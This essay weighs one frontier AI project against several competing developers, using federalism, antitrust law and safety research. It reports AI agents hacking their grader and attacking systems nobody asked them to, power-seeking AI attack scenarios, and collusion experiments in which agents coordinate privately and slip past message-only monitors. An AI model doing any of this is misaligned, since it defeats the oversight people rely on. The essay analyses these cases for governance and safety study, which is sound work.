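Developers have more capable models than the ones they sell, because they test and use new models internally before releasing them. Governments can also hold models back. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. The leading American companies compete with one another, but they are all subject to the same government.

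Rising training costs may reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training a leading model costs 100 billion dollars and the market for it is worth 250 billion, two companies can split the market and both make money. Chatham House expects that military spending may also help developers in smaller countries grow, which would make it harder for one or two actors to dominate.

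### The case for several centres

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, compares several competing projects with a single one that the US government creates by merging them or closing all but the leader. Forethought's first concern is who would expose wrongdoing. If a company's leaders secretly trained a model to obey them while it appeared to serve its users, only people who understand such models would be likely to notice. Rival companies employ many of these experts and could win customers by revealing the fraud. With only one project, most of them would work for the organization that needed watching.

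Competition also spreads access to advanced AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself may lose customers to a rival that sells something nearly as good. A single project would have no rivals, so it could keep its most powerful systems to itself and leave journalists, opposition parties and other countries with much weaker ones.

Several companies are also harder for a government to absorb than one. The president has limited time and could work far more closely with one project than with five. Forethought expects that a single project would also gain more of the government's other resources, such as its intelligence services, and that the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

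The designers of a single project could try to reproduce these checks by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, requiring it to publish its risk assessments, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought objects that such limits would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A monopoly that cut off its customers would break a rule, which it may be powerful enough to change, but it would not go out of business as a company with competitors would.

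This argument works best for faults that customers can see and care about. A company loses little business by neglecting a danger that would mostly harm people who aren't its customers. It may also stop selling its best model if it can earn more by using that model to build the next one.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that invites proposals for funding from the Foresight Institute, adds that ruthless people would compete to control an organization with ultimate power. A deceptive AI might also fool one organization's testers more easily than a whole industry's, since public use has often revealed faults that developers had missed. The essay also claims that, historically, concentrated power has gone with totalitarianism and divided power with human flourishing. This claim is weaker, because the essay compares no cases and the record of federations is much more mixed.

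### Whether more systems are safer

In their draft paper *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a more extreme future, in which AI systems pursue power for themselves. Suppose each system has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If many survive, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may be able to form coalitions with some of the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer that many survive, while accepting that long wars between AI systems could kill human bystanders.

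The opposite conclusion follows if one bad system can do irreparable damage. The table shows both extremes for ten systems whose chances of being aligned are independent.

| Chance that each system is aligned | Chance of safety with one system | With ten, if one aligned system is enough to protect people | With ten, if one misaligned system is enough to cause disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Almost none |
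| 90% | 90% | Almost certain | 35% |

Which column is closer to the truth depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If one system can release a virus faster than nine others can produce a vaccine, each additional system adds danger. The chances are also unlikely to be independent, because companies use similar training methods. If they all make the same mistake, ten systems would be little different from one.

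Starting with several developers does not guarantee ending with several. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simplest model, the first power-seeking AI attacks all its potential rivals as soon as it can. It wins if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind. If an attack takes about 6 days to prepare, a defence takes 3 and the lag is 60, the first AI almost certainly wins. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence 3 and the lag is 15, the second AI almost always survives. More developers usually means a shorter lag, which is a reason to keep several close together. Nobody knows the real times, however, and the model assumes that AI systems will seek power in this way.

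Forethought also proposes ways to keep human-run projects close in capability. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also require the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best. Both measures would limit the leader's advantage, but the second would create more copies of the weights that could be stolen.

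### The case for one project

Suppose two companies each need six more months to make a new model safe. If both wait, neither gains an advantage, but if only one waits, it loses customers to the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading companies as in this position. Appeals to conscience have not solved this problem. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, but no company paused.

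In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He reports similar but less serious incidents at other companies, including his own. These incidents are a reason to worry because they show that developers don't fully control what they build, although a single project could have the same kind of accident.

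Companies can also compete to be safer. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then become much more interested in adopting those practices. This is an executive's account of his own company's influence. He evidently does not think such competition is enough, since he now wants legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

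A merger would not end the race with China. Forethought points out that pooling all western computing power might lengthen the American lead, and that a project a year ahead can stop for six months without losing its lead. But China might pool its own resources in response, or try to slow the United States by blockading Taiwan. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause it at the crucial time. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one.

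A single project would leave fewer places to steal models from. If each of five companies had a 10 per cent chance of losing its weights, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 per cent. A single project could also use the government's best security. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought thinks centralization would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have a stronger motive to try. The government could instead require several companies to meet the same security standards.

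A single project would also leave outsiders less to verify. If five companies promise to stop training and each checks the other four, they need 20 sets of inspections. A shared inspector would need to do only five, and a single project would require one. But China would still want proof that the western project had stopped, and merging American companies would do little to provide it. Amodei instead proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, with access like that of employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic has begun doing this voluntarily.

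Perhaps the best argument for a single project is that if several companies sell a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, an attacker needs only the one with the weakest safeguards. In another essay, Amodei proposes to deal with this by regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing. That would leave several companies in business. It would work much better for models that companies run on their own computers, which a regulator can order them to switch off, than for open-weight models, which anyone with a copy can keep running.

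Forethought's best guess in 2024 was that a single western project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but Forethought called the question very uncertain. That judgment depends partly on its view that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks this risk is much higher, and that a single project would greatly reduce it, could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship.

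### May competitors agree to slow down?

If competing companies could agree to slow down together, they might get the main benefit of a single project without merging. In the summer of 2026, many people in the industry wanted at least the option to slow down. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Anthropic had already said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

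American competition law may forbid AI labs from agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds automatically, including agreements between competitors to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could closely resemble such an agreement.

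His example is a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, which stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but so is the chance that they all stop. If they sign a binding agreement, the legal risk is high. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the risk falls in between. The commitments, notices, inspections and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement.

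A safety defence might not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding endangered the public, calling it "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI may be different, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the companies. Felstead thinks a court might accept this, but few companies would want to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

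On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies, arguing that an agreement to slow down would make their subscriptions less valuable.

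Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements. This may be a weakness, because a 2007 Supreme Court ruling requires plaintiffs to have more than evidence that competitors acted alike, and executives who publicly support the same idea have not necessarily promised one another anything.

Even so, the suspicion behind competition law is reasonable here. A slowdown that the companies designed themselves could protect the leader from competitors. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and the plaintiffs' lead lawyer objected to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". If rivals act as a check on each other, a pact between them may weaken that check just when their interests coincide.

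A law could require every developer to stop at the same danger threshold. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. He also suggests that federal agencies publish guidance on which safety agreements they would tolerate, but this guidance would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies agreed to a looser arrangement, a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". A voluntary accord does little to protect a company that slows down when its competitors do not.

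### Sharing control of one project

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a reason to plan for a joint project even if one prefers competition. If AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to disarm other countries and in effect govern the world. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government could seize control of it first. The result might then be a hasty national project that nobody outside the country could restrain.

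Such plans are often called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but the label covers very different designs. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage offers one scenario and warns that different choices could lead to very different results. Forethought's 2026 proposal is unusually specific and takes as its model Intelsat, the consortium that countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites.

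The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training frontier models outside the project and hire one or more existing companies to do the work. Non-member countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get cheap access and a share of the profits.

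The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into a model or whether to release it, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need the consent of at least five other founders to make one.

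Two technical measures would help enforce these rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all of them. The project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that no one could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

Neither measure is secure against a determined host. American officials would control the sites of half the data centres, and engineers might be able to disable the switches. Splitting the weights protects a stored model, but a model has to be unlocked in some form to run, and someone might copy it then. Forethought proposes the encryption only if it is technically feasible.

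The partners' other protection is that the United States would need them. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, for example, and other members could withhold money, skilled people or access to their markets. These threats might persuade the United States to join and to keep its promises while the project was still buying chips. They would be much weaker once the project had a system that could replace what the partners supplied.

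A less ambitious design would limit what the central project may do. The project could train and test the basic models and share them with several companies to adapt and sell. Customers could choose between suppliers, but every supplier would depend on the project continuing to share its models. Alternatively, several developers could remain independent and need a central body's approval only to train a much more capable model. That body could delay all of them without having a powerful model of its own to misuse, though it might still favour some companies over others.

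Forethought would make its joint project temporary, with members negotiating a permanent arrangement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the United States began with a majority of the votes but accepted a limit of 40 per cent under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations and connect the calls, and a government in control of superintelligent AI might not need its partners for anything comparable.

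## Where the comparison with federalism fails for AI

Several writers have applied federal ideas to AI. Their proposals work best when they still divide power among governments or communities. It is less clear whether competing AI developers, or AI systems themselves, would check one another as states do.

### Two federal designs

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, treat some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system counts as an actor if others must plan around what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. A bank's fraud-detection system might qualify if it freezes accounts without human approval. Calling a system an actor in this sense doesn't imply that it is conscious or should have rights.

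Each actor has ways to check the others. People can refuse to use an AI system, governments can ban it, and companies can limit what it can do. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a "Madisonian" design with two layers. In the distributed layer, communities could veto an AI system after studying its likely effects, and public, private and open-source developers would compete. Any authority given to an AI system would expire unless someone renewed it. In the central layer, oversight bodies could demand evidence, and the law could bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing. They admit that such a design could deteriorate, with more and more committees and stalled decisions.

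Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, reject the usual defence of state AI laws, which is that they serve as experiments. They argue that fifty experiments do not show that the people subject to an AI system agreed to it. They draw on Althusius's idea of consociation, a union of communities that each keep their own authority. Under their approach, tribal governments, city councils and tenants' councils in public housing could authorize or refuse AI systems in their own domains. The federal government could offer money for adopting a system but could not force anyone to adopt it, and individuals could refuse systems that intrude on their conscience.

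One of Mei and Broyde's main cases is a 1978 Supreme Court decision that let stand a tribal rule denying membership to the children of women who married outside the tribe but accepting the children of men who did. Mei and Broyde would leave a tribe's use of AI to the tribe, even when outsiders find it controversial. Under this approach, a mother whose children an AI enrolment system excluded on these grounds would have to appeal to the government that had excluded them. Mei and Broyde also leave open which bodies should have this authority, and what happens when a city refuses a system that the state police already use.

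Extending the comparison to developers and AI systems requires six things to be true of them:

- their relative strength is fairly stable, and none is far stronger than the rest;
- each answers to a public of its own;
- they share rules and an arbiter;
- they have time to notice an abuse and resist it;
- no single one can do the worst harm alone;
- they do not collude.

### Strength and understanding

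Wyoming has the same legal powers and the same number of senators as California, which has more than 60 times as many people, and that ratio changes slowly. AI developers have no guaranteed standing of this kind. A rival can overtake a developer with one new model, and a developer that runs out of money can no longer check anyone's power. A government can also take a developer's models off the market, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026, while no president could suspend a US state. Developers that fail are also hard to replace, because only a handful of companies and governments have the clusters of chips needed to train frontier models, according to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026).

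Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points to a more basic kind of equality. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled can roughly follow each other's reasoning. Few legislators fully understand a central bank's decisions, for example, but they can compare inflation with the target, question the bank's governor and eventually appoint someone else. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work.

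If an AI system far surpassed its overseers in every relevant field, they could not follow its reasons, judge its answers, or be sure that their penalties had any effect. Rost argues that these checks would fail together because they all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate the system. His example is a hypothetical superintelligent system that has a limited role in government and at least tries to do its job. But he expects a milder version of the problem wherever AI capabilities grow faster than the tools for understanding them.

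Rost suggests, but does not analyse, a possible remedy in which several AI systems of similar ability watch one another. One system might well detect a fault in another that people would miss. But people would still have to decide whether to believe the report, which is hard if they cannot evaluate either system.

### Who answers to whom

Madison relied on officials having selfish reasons to defend their powers, and on voters being able to remove those officials. AI developers have similar motives, since they want to keep their customers and investors. But someone harmed by a model that other people use has no vote in the company that made it. That person has to go to a court or a government, so the check comes from outside the developers.

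AI systems have no public of their own. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe the authority of these systems as borrowed from the people and institutions that rely on them. In 2020, after cancelling school exams because of Covid-19, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and the outcry forced ministers to return to teachers' assessments. Voters had power over the algorithm only through the ministers. Public pressure can work this way as long as someone answerable to voters can withdraw the system.

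Giving AI systems the motive that Madison relied on would be dangerous. A governor who defends his office against the president is a useful check, but an AI system that defended its position against its developer would be resisting correction. Many safety researchers instead want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they cooperate when people correct them or shut them down. A system that fully accepts its developer's corrections cannot also be an independent check on that developer. A company might train it to refuse illegal orders, but the company would control the training. Five obedient systems therefore provide at most five centres of decision-making, one for each company that controls them, and running a million copies of one system does not add any.

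### Rules and an arbiter

The American states have legal rights against the federal government and a court that sometimes enforces them. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not make county sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not force states to expand Medicaid by threatening to withhold their existing Medicaid money, which made up more than a tenth of most state budgets. In 2018 it struck down a federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting.

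Mei and Broyde conclude from these cases that federal agencies may neither force states to use AI systems nor override states' authority to regulate them. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second goes too far. The rulings protect only state governments from being conscripted. Congress can still preempt state laws and directly regulate private companies, including AI developers.

American developers at least share courts and laws, but an American and a Chinese developer have no common court that could decide whether one of them had broken a promise to pause and then force that developer to stop. Open-weight models are even harder to govern, because the people running the copies may be unknown.

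Garrido-Merchán applies Elinor Ostrom's design principles to shared AI resources such as data cooperatives and publicly funded supercomputers. The principles may suit a shared data set well, but they are less suitable for the most dangerous uses of AI, partly because Ostrom's penalties start small. A farmer who takes too much water can pay a small fine and take less next season, but gradual punishment is much less useful when a first offence kills thousands of people.

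### Time to resist

Illinois could safely wait more than two months for the Supreme Court's decision on its National Guard because a lower court's block stayed in force while it waited. Similarly, states that resist a president may only need to hold out until the next election.

AI may leave governments and rivals less time to respond. California normally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, but in a hypothetical example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, an AI system needs only about six days to prepare an attack. A deadline that is reasonable for ordinary accidents could therefore be too long in an emergency. Rivals may also have no warning, because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them.

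Defenders can use AI too, and automated monitoring might detect an attack in minutes. This would help people notice an abuse, but it would not make courts or elections much faster. Nobody has yet used advanced AI to take over a government, so it is unknown how much monitoring would help against an attempt to seize power.

### When one centre is enough

Suppose power is divided among five independent centres, each with a 10 per cent chance of abusing it over some period. If a harm requires all five to abuse their power, its chance is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 per cent. If another harm can be caused by any one of them alone, its chance is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. With a single centre, either harm would have a 10 per cent chance, so dividing power makes the first ten thousand times less likely and the second about four times more likely.

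Five centres are somewhat safer than one if the harm requires at least two of them, provided that they are independent. The chance of harm is then about 8 per cent, which is below the risk from a single centre. If the harm requires three, the chance is less than 1 per cent.

American federalism is well suited to preventing someone from overturning a presidential election, because that usually requires help in several states. A state can oppress its own residents without any help, as Mississippi did for generations. That was a disaster for Black Mississippians, but the state could not impose its voting rules on Ohio. State borders limited some of the damage that a bad state could do, but no similar barrier limits the damage from a bad AI developer. If one developer's model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the harm could spread to every state and most other countries.

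### Failures that happen together

The figure of 0.001 per cent depends on the centres failing independently. Suppose instead that a shared cause, such as a flaw in common training data, could make all five fail at once. The table keeps each centre's total risk at 10 per cent and changes only how much of that risk is shared.

| Chance of a shared failure | Chance of harm that requires all five | Chance of harm that any one can cause |
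|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 28% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A shared risk of 1 per cent makes the harm that requires all five centres to fail about a thousand times more likely. It slightly reduces the other risk, because more of the failures happen together. In the last row all the failures are shared, so five centres are no different from one.

Language models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one set of results, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may be less independent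 of one another.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It suggests that the causes may include overlapping training data, similar training from human feedback and similar architectures. But these figures probably overstate any flaw the models share. The study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so even three sensible forecasters would make similar errors whenever events surprised everyone.

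Giving the same wrong answer is also very different from abusing power, and neither study measures the shared risk in the table, but they give a reason not to assume that it is zero. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting companies or model families may overstate how diverse a group of models is, and recommends testing how the models' behaviour is related. Leading developers also depend on the same few chip suppliers, and one government can give orders to all the American developers.

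National parties make states more likely to fail together too, but the rival party usually controls about half the states and has strong reasons to oppose an abuse. AI developers that share a flaw may have no such opponent, because they may all be unaware of it.

### Collusion

Independent centres may also choose to work together. Madison wanted the states to cooperate against an overbearing national government, but the Constitution forbids them to make compacts with one another without Congress's consent. State legislatures mostly act in public, which makes an alliance hard to hide. Competition law restrains agreements between AI companies. Most of the evidence on whether AI systems work together comes from experiments.

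In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents joint tasks, such as allocating software jobs or arranging hospital transfers. They let two agents in a group communicate privately, without giving them a goal of their own. Judged by their actions, the pairs gained an advantage with about 58 per cent of the 19 models, but a separate AI judge found collusion in the conversations of only about 11 per cent of the models.

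One explanation is that a monitor who reads only the messages will miss much of the collusion. Another is that some pairs coordinated better without colluding. In one message that Nakamura and colleagues give as an example, an agent claims a task that suits it and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplication. Agents also planned in writing to collude and then often did not act on the plan. A monitor therefore needs to check both what agents write and what they do.

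Competition does not necessarily prevent agents from colluding either. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 1,869 private messages that pairs of agents sent in 31 rounds of a bluffing game. About 93 per cent contained phrases typical of planning, such as "let's target", though the search also counted phrases as ordinary as "I suggest". In some messages, agents called their bond "unbreakable". People also form alliances in such games, and the experiment is weak evidence of how often agents would collude at work. But it shows that rival agents can cooperate openly against others when they have a private channel.

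Being able to communicate could also help AI systems defend against a dangerous system, because they could warn one another about it. But they may also use this ability to collude. If people can read the messages and check the systems' actions against them, they may be able to keep some of the benefit of the warnings.

### Spreading the defence

The 41 per cent figure assumes that nobody tries to stop a centre that goes wrong. Suppose each well-behaved centre has an independent 50 per cent chance of stopping each abuse. The chance that at least one abuse succeeds then falls to about 4 per cent, well below the 10 per cent risk from a single unchecked centre. If each has only about a 35 per cent chance, five centres are no safer than one. The argument for several developers therefore depends heavily on how well they can detect and stop one another's abuses.

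There is some evidence that AI developers can detect faults in each other's models. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models were good at keeping to their instructions when users tried to override them, but were easier than two of OpenAI's models to talk out of their safeguards. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned, but three of OpenAI's were more willing than its o3 model to help with misuse.

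OpenAI and Anthropic were evidently each willing to publish weaknesses in the other's models and to let the other do the same. But the exercise was voluntary and covered only models that were already public. A company secretly training a model to serve its leaders would hardly submit it for testing. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched OpenAI's own research priorities, so the tests seem to have confirmed known problems more than they uncovered new ones. Neither company gained the power to make the other fix a fault or withdraw a model. Anthropic's more recent use of outside evaluators could reveal more, but it is voluntary too.

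Detection may also come too late. If someone has already released a virus, customers can't undo that by abandoning a model that rivals have exposed.

A single centre has a different weakness, because nobody may be left to correct it. Rost calls a lone superintelligent authority a catastrophic single point of failure. Suppose that other centres could repair the harm done by one of five, but that nobody could repair the harm done by a single centre. The single centre would be the worse choice if irreparable harm were more than about four times as bad as repairable harm, even though the risk of harm is only 10 per cent with one centre and 41 per cent with five. This argument fails if one of the five could also do irreparable harm.

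### What carries over

Federalism remains useful for controlling how governments use AI. A president who wants to use an AI system to purge voter rolls or direct local police needs records and officers that mostly belong to states and cities. If they refuse, the Supreme Court's ruling on sheriffs gives them a good argument that Congress cannot make them run the system. This is the strongest part of Mei and Broyde's proposal, because it relies on governments with their own powers and a court whose authority both sides accept.

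This protection may weaken as AI improves. State and local employees have checked presidents partly because the federal government has too few people to do their work. If AI systems could do much of that work, a president would need their cooperation less, just as federal agents in Minneapolis could operate without the city's police. States would then need to protect their control of records and equipment as well as their right to refuse to help.

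The two layers in *The Digital Gorilla* also make sense if they divide tasks according to how many centres must take part for a harm to occur. Rules against helping to make biological weapons have to bind every developer, because one exception may be enough for the harm to occur. Secretly manipulating what voters read is harder if people can compare several independent AI systems, which is a reason to keep more than one.

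Bednar's argument that safeguards need different weaknesses also applies to AI. A sixth company that trains on the same data, buys the same chips and hires the same auditor as five existing ones may add very little protection. An evaluator with its own tests, its own funding and the legal power to delay a release could add more, even if it builds no models.
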